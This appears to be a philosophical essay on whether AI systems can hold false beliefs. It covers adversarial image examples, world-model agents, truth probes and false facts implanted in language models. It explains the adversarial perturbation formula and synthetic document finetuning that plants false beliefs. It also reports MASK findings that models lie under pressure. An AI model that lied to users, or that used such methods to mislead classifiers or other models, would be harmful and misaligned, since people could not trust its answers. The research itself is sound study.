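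People with aphantasia may have visual imagery without being aware of it. The philosopher Bence Nanay argues that mental imagery can be unconscious, since nothing in its definition requires anyone to experience it. *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that scanned the brains of people with aphantasia as they tried to imagine visual stimuli. Their early visual cortex, where the brain begins to process what the eyes see, still produced patterns related to what they were trying to imagine, although the activity differed in important ways from ordinary imagery. Fleming and Dijkstra, in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, suggest that exactly how the brain encodes imagery may affect whether it reaches awareness.

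Researchers might be able to tell from patterns in someone's visual cortex what that person is trying to imagine, even if the rest of the brain doesn't use those patterns. To show that the patterns are unconscious imagery, researchers would need evidence that the patterns affect what the person remembers or does.

No experiment on aphantasia shows what would happen to someone who lost every way of representing what is not actual. *Explaining Imagination* (Langland-Hassan, 2020) begins with a thought experiment about a person who wakes up without any imagination. This person couldn't make up a lie, worry about the future, or treat a novel as fiction. They would somehow have to fit the novel's events into their view of the real world. If so, losing imagination would give them more false beliefs.

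Langland-Hassan doubts that anyone could lose imagination and otherwise stay the same, because he thinks imagining is just using beliefs, desires and intentions in complex reasoning and planning. His view makes imagining depend on states such as beliefs, without implying the reverse. He suggests that crickets, crocodiles and crayfish arguably can't imagine, and his account allows that they could have simple beliefs.

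A defender of (3) would reply that the person who can't treat a novel as fiction doesn't believe the novel either, because without imagination they have no beliefs. People with aphantasia aren't a counterexample, since they can read a novel without believing it and so don't lack the kind of imagination in question.

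## Image classifiers and learned world models

Engineers can build a system that never had the capacity to represent what is not actual, whereas nobody can remove that capacity from a person and leave the rest of the person unchanged. Engineers can also record the system's internal states and alter them one at a time. The berry robot's engineers chose its stored grids themselves, but many systems that work with images and video learn their internal patterns from data, so even the people who build them have to investigate what the patterns represent.

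### How an image classifier learns

An *image classifier* takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and uses several layers of simple calculations to produce a label, such as "panda". Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable *weights*, adds up the results and passes new numbers on. Engineers start with random weights and a large set of photographs that people have labelled. For each photograph, a training program measures how far the classifier's answer is from the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the classifier also labels new photographs well.

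The engineers don't specify which patterns the network should use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

The vehicles in such a network are *activations*, the numbers that its layers produce for a particular image. In the early layers, they are usually arranged by position, like the robot's grid. By the second-to-last layer, they often form a list where each number measures how strongly the image shows some pattern. These numbers encode information by intensity rather than with words, so they are sensory-like in at least that respect. The final layer combines them into a score for each label. A high score for "gibbon" doesn't resemble a gibbon, so it works more like the "B" on the robot's map.

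### The panda labelled "gibbon"

In a famous example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a classifier labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after an alteration too small for people to see. The classifier gave the new label with 99.3 per cent confidence, according to Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

To make the alteration, a program works out for each number in the image whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error. It then moves every number by the same tiny amount, ε, in that direction:

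η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the weights, J is the error and η is the alteration. The term ∇ₓ J shows how changing each number in the image affects the error, and "sign" keeps only the direction of that effect.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a score depends on 150,000 numbers, each with a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. If we raise or lower each number by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.004. If we instead move each number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score changes by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5, nearly 400 times as much.

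Researchers first suspected that these *adversarial images* worked because of accidents in the training photographs. Ilyas and colleagues tested a different explanation. They altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, almost invisibly until a classifier gave each one a new label. They then replaced the correct label with the new one. To a person, the altered collection seems full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

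The new network scored 63.3 per cent when the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original collection. In a harder version, they gave all the photographs in a class the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that learned what those dogs visibly look like would then call ordinary dogs cats, but the new network still labelled 43.7 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly.

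The alterations therefore seem to contain patterns that correlate with cats in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns *non-robust features* because they help predict the label, but a small alteration can make them indicate the wrong label. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar patterns, which also explains why an image that fools one network often fools others.

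### Wrong about the animal, right about the pattern

If the altered panda image contains a pattern that was evidence of a gibbon in the training photographs, perhaps the classifier correctly registered that pattern and made no mistake. This is a better defence than saying that "gibbon" means whatever causes that label, which would bring back the disjunction problem.

But the defence applies to the activations more than to the label. If a number in the second-to-last layer measures the pattern, it is high because the pattern is there, so it is accurate. During training, however, a high score for "gibbon" reduced the error only if people had labelled the photograph "gibbon". If the altered panda had been in the training set, it would have been labelled "panda", and a high score for "gibbon" would have increased the error. On a theory that bases content on function, training can therefore give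 the score the content "gibbon", which is false of the panda even if the activations behind it are accurate.

Suppose the original classifier and the new network in the CIFAR-10 experiment both label the same altered image of a dog "cat". Judged by the labels each was trained on, the original classifier is wrong and the new network is right, because the original learned from photographs of dogs labeled "dog", while the new network learned from altered images like this one labeled "cat".

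Someone who wants to sort photographs by animal will say that both networks are wrong. This standard comes from the user's purpose, so it doesn't matter how either network learned. If the user starts searching for photographs that contain the invisible pattern instead, the altered dog photograph becomes a correct result, even though the network hasn't changed.

Content fixed by training doesn't change in this way, but it still depends on people. If the people who labelled the photographs had called every langur a gibbon, training would have given the score a content more like "gibbon or langur". We could still insist that the score *should* mean "gibbon", but only because the engineers wanted it to. The classifier is somewhere between the fuel gauge, whose function people assigned, and Dretske's animals, which learn from the consequences of what they do.

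Buckner argues that the pattern might be an *artifact*, a by-product of how a system processes its input, rather than random noise or a real feature of gibbons. Artifacts can be useful for prediction. For example, you can use a lens flare to work out where the light was coming from, although there was no flare in the scene. Alternatively, the pattern might be a real feature that people can't perceive, just as some birds see differences in plumage that are invisible to most of us. Buckner adds that whether something is an artifact can depend on our purposes, since a film director may want lens flares.

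He also argues that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image "really" depicts, because someone generated it just to make people and networks disagree. This is plausible for images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a network confidently labels as an object. It is less plausible for the panda, because the altered image comes from a photograph of a panda, and a tiny change in brightness doesn't give it a new subject. Other cases involve physical objects. A stop sign is still a stop sign when stickers make a classifier label it a yield sign.

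In an experiment that Buckner describes, people could often guess which label a network would give to a meaningless image. One explanation is that networks capture what things look like to people but can't distinguish this from what they are. The observer of the Ames room can say that the woman looks taller while denying that she is. A classifier has only one score for "gibbon", so it can't represent that something looks like a gibbon but isn't one. It can still mistake something for a gibbon, and its ability to correct that error is limited.

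Researchers still disagree about what adversarial images exploit. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the added patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter test for non-robust features. If they are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes images that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's particular weights. With a bug, the alteration may not have added a gibbon-like pattern, so we can't defend the network by saying that it correctly registered one.

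On any of these accounts, an ordinary classifier makes its mistake without an imagined scenario, because it passes the image through its layers and generates no alternative to it. *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence* (Gan, 2025) describes a robot that instead identifies chairs by simulation. It builds a three-dimensional model of an object from several pictures, drops the model from various angles to find out how it can stand, and then drops a simulated person onto it. If the person comes to rest in a sitting position, the robot classifies the object as a chair. After training on only 30 examples, it was 97 per cent accurate on a test set of 300 images. This robot's mistakes can involve an imagined scenario, as when a real chair has a hidden crack in one leg and the simulation wrongly represents it as able to bear a person's weight.

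### A video model that predicts hidden parts of a scene

V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learns from video without labels. During training, a program hides part of a video. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into activations, and a second network, the predictor, uses them to predict the activations for the hidden part. Predicting activations instead of pixels lets the model leave out fine detail that is hard to predict.

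In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used a method from research on infants to test what the model had learned about physics. They showed the model pairs of videos that were alike except that one contained something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. As each video played, the model predicted the activations for the next frames. The researchers measured the distance between these predictions and the activations that the frames actually produced, and called this distance *surprise*. They counted the model as correct on a pair if the impossible video had the higher surprise.

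V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on the IntPhys test set, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50 per cent on each. Untrained networks performed close to chance. A model that predicted pixels and two multimodal language models, now superseded, did only slightly better than the untrained networks. The language models had a different task, however, because they had to say in words which video was impossible.

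The results also varied by concept. On GRASP, a smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98.1 per cent on whether objects need support and 70.7 per cent on whether they continue to exist when hidden. On solidity, collisions and constancy of colour, it was not significantly better than untrained networks. These are best-case scores, because for each concept and model the researchers chose the length of earlier video that gave the best result.

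*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that, in several V-JEPA models, surprise rose and fell in much the same way during the possible and impossible videos. A score based on average surprise is therefore very sensitive to noise. An answer counts as correct if the average is 0.501 for the impossible video and 0.500 for the possible one, just as it would if they were 0.9 and 0.5. Noise alone would push accuracy towards 50 per cent, so it can't explain a score of 98 per cent. But the score doesn't measure how strongly the model expected the ball.

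V-JEPA's prediction is a good candidate for a false state. If V-JEPA predicts activations for a visible ball and the screen drops to reveal nothing, the prediction seems to misrepresent what the video shows next. No person had to label anything as a ball, because the hidden part of each training video supplied the standard of correctness. But the prediction may not be about a *ball*. Training compared it only with the encoder's own activations, so a critic could say that it is about those activations, which is another form of the distality problem.

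Garrido and colleagues describe V-JEPA as imagining the future of a video. The model does generate the prediction itself, before the matching frames arrive. But the prediction is about how this video actually continues, and nothing marks it as only a possibility, so it is closer to picturing the inside of one's fridge than to supposing something. V-JEPA can be wrong without a decoupled representation, contrary to premise (3).

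Its "surprise" is also very different from the surprise Davidson linked to belief. In these tests, the researchers calculated the distance, and the model didn't use it to revise anything.

### An agent trained on imagined sequences

Dreamer, an agent from Google DeepMind, learns largely from imagined events. It has a *world model*, which predicts the results of actions, an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). The same design learned more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*.

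The training process has four parts, which run alongside one another:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a program records the images, actions and rewards.
2. The world model learns from these recordings to predict what follows each action.
3. Starting from a recorded moment, the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and they repeat this to produce a short imagined sequence.
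4. The critic learns to estimate the rewards in these sequences, and the program adjusts the actor to favour actions that do better than the critic expected.

These sequences are imagined scenarios, and the program keeps them apart from the recordings so that the world model doesn't learn from them as if they had happened. The states themselves aren't marked as real or imagined, so the actor receives the same kind of state in both cases. Dijkstra and colleagues suggested that a brain that reuses its perceptual system for imagination has to work out which of its activity reflects reality. Dreamer reuses its world model in a similar way, but it doesn't have to work this out because the training program keeps the imagined sequences separate.

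A false state could occur in two places. While the agent is acting, its *recurrent state*, which carries information from one moment to the next, could misrepresent the current situation. For example, it might still represent a monster behind a wall after the monster has left. An imagined sequence could also misrepresent what would happen if the agent took certain actions.

The imagined sequences of such agents can contain obvious mistakes. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained Dreamer and four similar agents on Pong, a table-tennis video game. They froze each world model and let a separate program choose the moves. In the sequences the models generated, balls disappeared, reversed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off the paddle.

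The researchers inspected pictures of these sequences, so some of the mistakes might have been in the pictures but not in the states behind them. But they also trained new actors entirely inside the frozen world models, and those actors played the real game badly. On Pong's scale of −21 to 21, Dreamer's average score fell from −5.5 to −20.9, and another agent, STORM, fell from 18.7 to −21. These results come from one training run per agent.

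One possible explanation is that a world model needs to be accurate only near the situations the agent is currently encountering, and that new recordings keep correcting it. Lu and colleagues found partial support for this when they froze agents' world models partway through training. Dreamer got worse, but one of the other agents did not. A false imagined sequence may therefore do little harm while the agent is still gathering experience, and much more harm once it has stopped.

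*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that a successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* from recordings alone, by practising inside its world model. So a world model can be accurate enough for a long and complicated task without correction from the agent's own play, though it may still contain mistakes that don't affect that task.

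The earlier Dreamer also directly tests premise (3). It learns from imagined sequences, but when it acts, its actor chooses an action based on the current state, without looking ahead. To imagine, the agent needs its *dynamics predictor*, which fills in what the next observation would be. When the agent acts, it uses an actual observation instead. If engineers deleted the dynamics predictor after training, the agent could no longer imagine anything, but it would choose its actions as before.

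Suppose the agent's recurrent state represents a monster behind the wall when there is none, and the agent takes a detour. After the deletion, the same state would arise in the same way and cause the same detour. Premise (3) implies that the state could be false before the deletion but not after. A defender could reply that past imagining is enough. But (3) would then be a claim about how a system has to learn, and it is hard to see why a state could be false in an agent that practised in imagination if an identical state could not be false in an agent that practised in the real game.

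### Plans in an agent without a world model

Engineers gave Dreamer a component for imagining. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for something similar in an agent with no explicit world model. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates these numbers three times before each move.

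The researchers trained probes to predict, from the 32 numbers for a square, whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square and which way. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. These probes did much better than probes that received only the board, which suggests that the network itself represented the agent's future moves.

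Together, the answers for all the squares formed routes, often linking boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles it first represented a direct route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the extra processing made the routes more accurate predictions of its later actions.

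A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern of numbers that the probe associated with "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted to the start of the long route. An alteration succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with patterns from untrained, random probes.

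| What the researchers redirected | Patterns used | Success in layer 1 | Success in layer 2 | Success in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | From random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The path of a box | From random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

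Results varied widely among the random probes, but the trained probes did better in every comparison. In the examples the researchers examined, the routes the probes decoded from the network also changed, so the alterations seem to have changed the agent's plan and not just its next move.

You can't tell from a system's design whether it represents situations that are not actual. Dreamer has a component for imagining but doesn't use it when choosing an action. The Sokoban agent has no such component, but it represents routes it may never take. Bush and colleagues leave open how often other agents learn to do this in other environments.

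These routes are not clear examples of false states. When the researchers added "never" to a square on the short route, the agent usually went the other way, which made "never" true. The route is like the robot's goal grid in that the agent changes the world to fit it. The direct route that the network later replaced is a better example of an error, since it had a box going where the agent couldn't usefully push it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the network represented that route as merely possible. Leahy and Carey suggest that young children treat a guess as a fact, and the network might have done the same until a better guess replaced it.

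### From misrepresentation to belief

All these systems have states that could be false, or at least inaccurate, but that alone doesn't make them beliefs. A belief usually lasts after the evidence for it is gone, combines with other information, and can guide different actions when the believer has different goals.

| System | What could be false | Imagined scenario | How long the state lasts | What it affects |
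|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image classifier | The score for a label | None | Until the next image | The label |
| V-JEPA | A prediction of hidden or later frames | A self-produced prediction, but not a decoupled one | Only while the model processes the video | The surprise that researchers calculate |
| Dreamer | Its state while acting, or the result of an imagined action | During training, but not when choosing actions | From one moment to the next | Actions, and predictions of images and rewards |
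| Sokoban agent | A route that cannot work | Future routes, possibly represented as facts | Across several moves, with revisions | The agent's moves and the paths of boxes |

The ordinary classifier has the weakest claim to beliefs. Its score for "gibbon" disappears when the next image arrives, and the classifier doesn't combine it with anything it registered earlier. Its weights do last, and they might amount to a standing belief that a certain pattern goes with gibbons. But that belief might be true even though the label on the panda is false, because the pattern *did* go with gibbons in the training photographs. The classifier can also use this belief only to produce labels, whereas Myers expects a belief to support many inferences.

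V-JEPA combines information across frames, which it must do to predict that a hidden ball will reappear. But in the physics tests it had no goals and took no actions, so its predictions didn't guide anything. If a robot used those predictions to decide where to reach, the case for calling them beliefs would be stronger, though the predictions might be the same.

Dreamer's recurrent state comes closer to a belief. It depends on the previous state, the last action and the latest observation, so it can carry information about something that is no longer in view. The actor, the critic and the components that predict rewards and reconstruct images all use this state, so a single mistake in it could affect several processes. But if an agent has learned only one task, it is hard to tell whether the state represents how things are ("there is a monster behind the wall") or merely triggers a particular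 response ("go round the wall").

Dreamer 4 makes this easier to separate, because one agent can learn several tasks. In its network, information about the current task can influence the choice of action but can't directly influence how the agent represents the world. The same representation can then serve different tasks, much as one belief can combine with different desires. If Dreamer 4 wrongly represented a cave as empty, the mistake could in principle mislead it whether its task was to mine or to find shelter. Researchers could test whether a particular state works like this by altering it, as Bush and colleagues did, and then giving the agent different tasks.

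## Attributing false beliefs to language models

The berry robot represents only the bush in front of it, so if it has any beliefs, it is fairly clear which of its states they are. A language model can continue a news report, a fairy tale or a pamphlet claiming that the Earth is flat. It represents many situations that aren't real, so it is hard to tell what distinguishes the things it holds true from the other things it represents.

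A language model can represent the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia without believing it. It may do so when it reads a wrong answer in a quiz, writes about a confused tourist, or works out what would follow if the parliament moved. If the model does believe the claim, its internal states or their effects should differ from those in these cases.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to capture this kind of difference by finding out which propositions a system represents and what attitude it takes to each, such as believing it, supposing it or wanting it to be true. His ideal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. Discovering that the concepts "Sydney" and "capital" are active in a model would fall well short of this, because both would be active in the quiz, the story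 and the supposition.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then change these lists and pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model uses the last list to calculate a probability for every possible next token. In *pre-training*, a program goes through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers used in these calculations, to make the actual next token more probable. In *fine-tuning*, developers adjust the weights further, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

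### Whether a model's states aim at truth

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues grant that models represent the world but doubt that all of them have beliefs. They hold that a belief, unlike other representations, is defective if it is false. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, you can imagine that you are without making a mistake, but believing it is a mistake even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen.

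By this standard, a model that has only been pre-trained may have no beliefs. Pre-training favours whatever improves the prediction of text, so a false but simple picture of the world would fulfil its function if it predicted the text well. Fine-tuning can change this. If people reward truthful answers, the states that produce those answers gain the further function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera might have a similar effect. They think training on true text might too, but only if someone selected it for its truth.

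Theories of biological function give some reason to doubt the claim about pre-training. On Millikan's theory, a frog's state can be false even though evolution selected frogs only for surviving. Pre-training might likewise have favoured a state because it matched the world and so helped to predict text. That state would be false when it didn't match. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make much the same point about people, who track the truth in some areas even though evolution selected their ancestors for reproducing.

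Hofweber and colleagues could answer that training a model to predict text often rewards something other than truth. Knowing what flat-earthers think helps more in predicting what one will write next than knowing the actual shape of the Earth. But a model predicting millions of writers probably does better if it also represents the facts most of them describe. Fine-tuning doesn't purely reward truth either, because people reward what they *believe* to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. If everyone who rated the answers thought Sydney was Australia's capital, fine-tuning would reward that mistake.

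In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers argues that thought in general does not require senses. For example, a "pure thinker" that had never sensed anything could still think about mathematics. If he is right, lacking senses like the berry robot's does not by itself prevent a model trained only on text from having beliefs.

### Four criteria

Even if a model's states can aim at truth, researchers need to know which states are its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria that a state can meet to varying degrees.

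*Accuracy* requires that the candidate state mostly matches the facts on subjects where we expect the model to be right. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it does so well, and false beliefs would rarely explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy, and assume the speaker is right about the rain.

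*Coherence* requires the state to treat sentences with the same meaning alike and to be logically consistent. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. This consistency should also extend to combined sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

*Uniformity* requires that the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is pragmatic. A model that marked truth differently for every subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't use those marks to find out what it believes about a new subject.

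*Use* requires that the state affects what the model outputs, in the way a belief would, and doesn't merely correlate with truth.

The accuracy criterion makes it awkward to attribute false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs because they are easier to identify, and leave detecting systematically false ones for later. For now, a state that was false about most things would not count as belief, so a model can have false beliefs only if most of its beliefs are true. Davidson said something similar about people. This is plausible for them, but a model could in principle learn from text full of falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that it might be better to ask whether such a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training.

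### Reading truth with a probe

The usual tool for finding such a state is a *probe*, a small classifier like those that read the Sokoban agent's routes from its activations. To build a probe for truth, researchers give the model a few hundred statements that they know to be true or false. For each statement they record the activations, *h*, at one layer, usually at the last token. The probe calculates a score from these numbers and turns it into a probability that the statement is true:

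s = w · h + b, and P(true) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until true statements tend to get high scores and false ones low scores. The probe's input is only the activations, not the statement itself. Researchers then test the probe on statements that weren't in its training set.

A high score on this test doesn't show that the probe has found what the model takes to be true. The test has to use statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones usually share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected either property would score almost as well.

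Herrmann and Levinstein give an example from their earlier work. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Activations, unlike a camera grid, can represent the content of a negated sentence, so the fault seems to lie in what the probes had learned to detect.

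A toy model with two numbers per statement shows how this can happen.

| Statement | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| True, no negation | 1 | 1 |
| False, no negation | −1 | −1 |
| True, negated | 1 | −1 |
| False, negated | −1 | 1 |

The first number tracks whether a statement is true. The second does too for statements without negation, but it is reversed for negated ones. A probe trained only on statements without negation can use the first number, the second or their sum, and it will be right every time on such statements. On negated statements, a probe that uses the first number is still always right, one that uses the second is always wrong, and one that uses the sum always gets a score of 0, so it does no better than chance.

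The toy model suggests training probes on both kinds of statement, which helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes still failed after some training on *other* negated sentences. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found that the direction of truth in a model's activations seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported a pattern like the one in the table, with one direction that tracks truth generally and another that depends on negation. They built a more reliable probe by separating the two. Researchers now also routinely check probes on several sets of statements. These improvements make a probe better at distinguishing true statements from false ones, but they don't establish that it detects what the model believes.

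### Fifty disagreements

Suppose a probe classifies 1,000 new statements as true or false, and 950 of its classifications match the facts. The 50 mismatches could reflect the model's false beliefs or the probe's errors.

The score can't tell us. The probe disagrees with the facts if it correctly reads a false belief, but also if it misreads a true one. If it misreads a false belief, the two mistakes cancel and it agrees with the facts. So if the model has a belief about every statement, F of its beliefs are false, the probe misreads M beliefs, and B of the misread beliefs are false ones, the number of disagreements is F + M − 2B. All these cases give 50:

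| False beliefs (F) | Misread beliefs (M) | False beliefs that the probe misreads (B) | Disagreements with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

In the last case, the model has 100 false beliefs, twice the number of disagreements. The probe detects 40 of these false beliefs, misses 60 and adds 10 false alarms.

Training a probe to match the truth pushes it away from reading a model's false beliefs. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would output "true" for that statement. But the label is "false", so training counts the correct reading as an error and adjusts the probe's weights to remove it. If some other property of the activations matches the facts better than the model's beliefs do, the probe will learn to read that property instead. A probe trained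 this way is therefore a poor detector of false beliefs, and it can get worse at detecting them as its accuracy on the labels improves.

Researchers can test each of the 50 statements further to tell the two explanations apart. For the statement about Sydney, the tests might go as follows.

| Test | If the model has the false belief | If the probe has misread the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the statement, or negate it | The reading follows the meaning | The reading changes with the wording |
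| Ask for an itinerary that includes Australia's parliament | The itinerary goes to Sydney | The itinerary goes to Canberra |
| Train a second probe on statements about other subjects | The second probe also reads "true" | The second probe usually reads "false" |
| Shift the activations towards "false" in the probe's direction | The itinerary changes to Canberra | The itinerary still goes to Canberra |

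For the third test, if two probes each misread 5 per cent of 1,000 statements at random, they would both misread only about 2.5 of them (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they share 40 of their 50 disagreements with the labels, chance can't explain the overlap. But two probes can share a flaw, such as reading what most people believe, so this test isn't enough without the others.

The model may also have no belief about a statement. For example, it might name a different person each time it is asked who the mayor of a small town is. The probe still outputs a number, which might fall on the wrong side of the threshold even though there is no belief to misread.

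A more direct check would be to count how many of the model's known false beliefs the probe finds. Researchers would have to know about these beliefs without relying on the probe, which is difficult. One way is to instill the false beliefs in the model themselves.

### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make a model believe false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the standard temperature is 350 °F). They compared three methods. The simplest was to put a persuasive instruction at the start of a conversation. The second was to edit the weights that seemed to store the fact. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

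They then measured what they call *belief depth*, first by checking whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Weight editing mostly failed this test, while the instruction and the documents both did well.

Next they tested whether the model would keep the claim when challenged. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The model often abandoned the claim if it had only been given it in an instruction, but after training on documents it usually kept the claim and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Encouraging a reasoning model to think for longer made little difference. In one case, the model noted that 350 °F was the common advice and still answered 450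 °F.

The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. Myers holds that a state cut off from the rest of a subject's reasoning is not a belief. On this view, the model doesn't clearly believe the law, although it acts on the law in many contexts.

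Finally, the researchers examined the models' internal states with ordinary probes, trained on true and false statements of general knowledge. After either the instruction or the documents, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. This is a reason for caution about the probes, because the model dropped the instructed claim under pressure, yet the probes still registered it as a belief. Perhaps such probes detect what is true *according to the current text*, which would also make a character's mistaken opinion look like the model's own.

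In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any difference between implanted falsehoods and the truth. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. For each of these 60 subjects, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true from false, then tested it on the one left out. These *adversarial probes* detected most of the implanted falsehoods. The only ones they missed were plausible and came from documents, including all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before then.

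The model represents most implanted falsehoods differently from what it learned earlier, but this need not mean that it disbelieves them. The invented documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up on this. But one part of the probe also responded to hypothetical scenarios, so implanted facts may resemble suppositions in some respects. If researchers could show that the model *uses* this resemblance, for example by setting an implanted claim aside when it matters, that would be good evidence that the model never fully believed the claim.

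### Wrong answers and lies

A language model can give the wrong temperature for an oven without having a false belief about it, because the model's output can conflict with its other states. Two measures of a model's beliefs rely on questions, and they treat this possibility differently.

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's *credence*, or degree of belief, in terms of the probabilities that it already assigns to words. They ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probability of every way of saying yes and of every way of saying no. The credence is the share that goes to yes:

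cr(p) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose that, for the claim about Sydney, the model gives a probability of 6 per cent to yes, 54 per cent to no, and 40 per cent to evasions such as a remark that it is only an AI. Leaving out the evasions, its credence is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.1. If evasions were counted, a model that evades most questions would seem to doubt almost everything. But Hofweber and colleagues say that this method measures only *revealed* belief and doesn't work for a model that has learned to lie.

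The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, separates honesty from accuracy by questioning a model with and without pressure to lie. One prompt pressures the model to say something false, for instance by asking it to defend a company's reputation. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, and if the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. The researchers count an answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, even if the answer is true.

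| | The model answers "Canberra" under pressure | The model answers "Sydney" under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral answers: "Canberra"** | Honest, with a true belief | A lie, with a true belief |
| **Neutral answers: "Sydney"** | A lie that happens to be true | Honest, with a false belief |

Only the bottom row contains false beliefs, and an ordinary accuracy test would mark one of its two cells as correct. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which suggests that many of their false answers don't come from false beliefs. But the method assumes that the neutral answers are sincere, so a model that gave the same false answer under every prompt would count as honestly mistaken.

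Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can recognise *other people's* false beliefs. In one task, a user says that they believe a claim and then asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, even if the claim is false. GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, was right 98.2 per cent of the time when the claim was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. It often corrected the claim instead of acknowledging the belief, so it failed to distinguish what the user believed from what was true. This doesn't show that the model itself believed anything false about the subject of the claim, and if anything the corrections suggest the opposite.

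### The role-play objection

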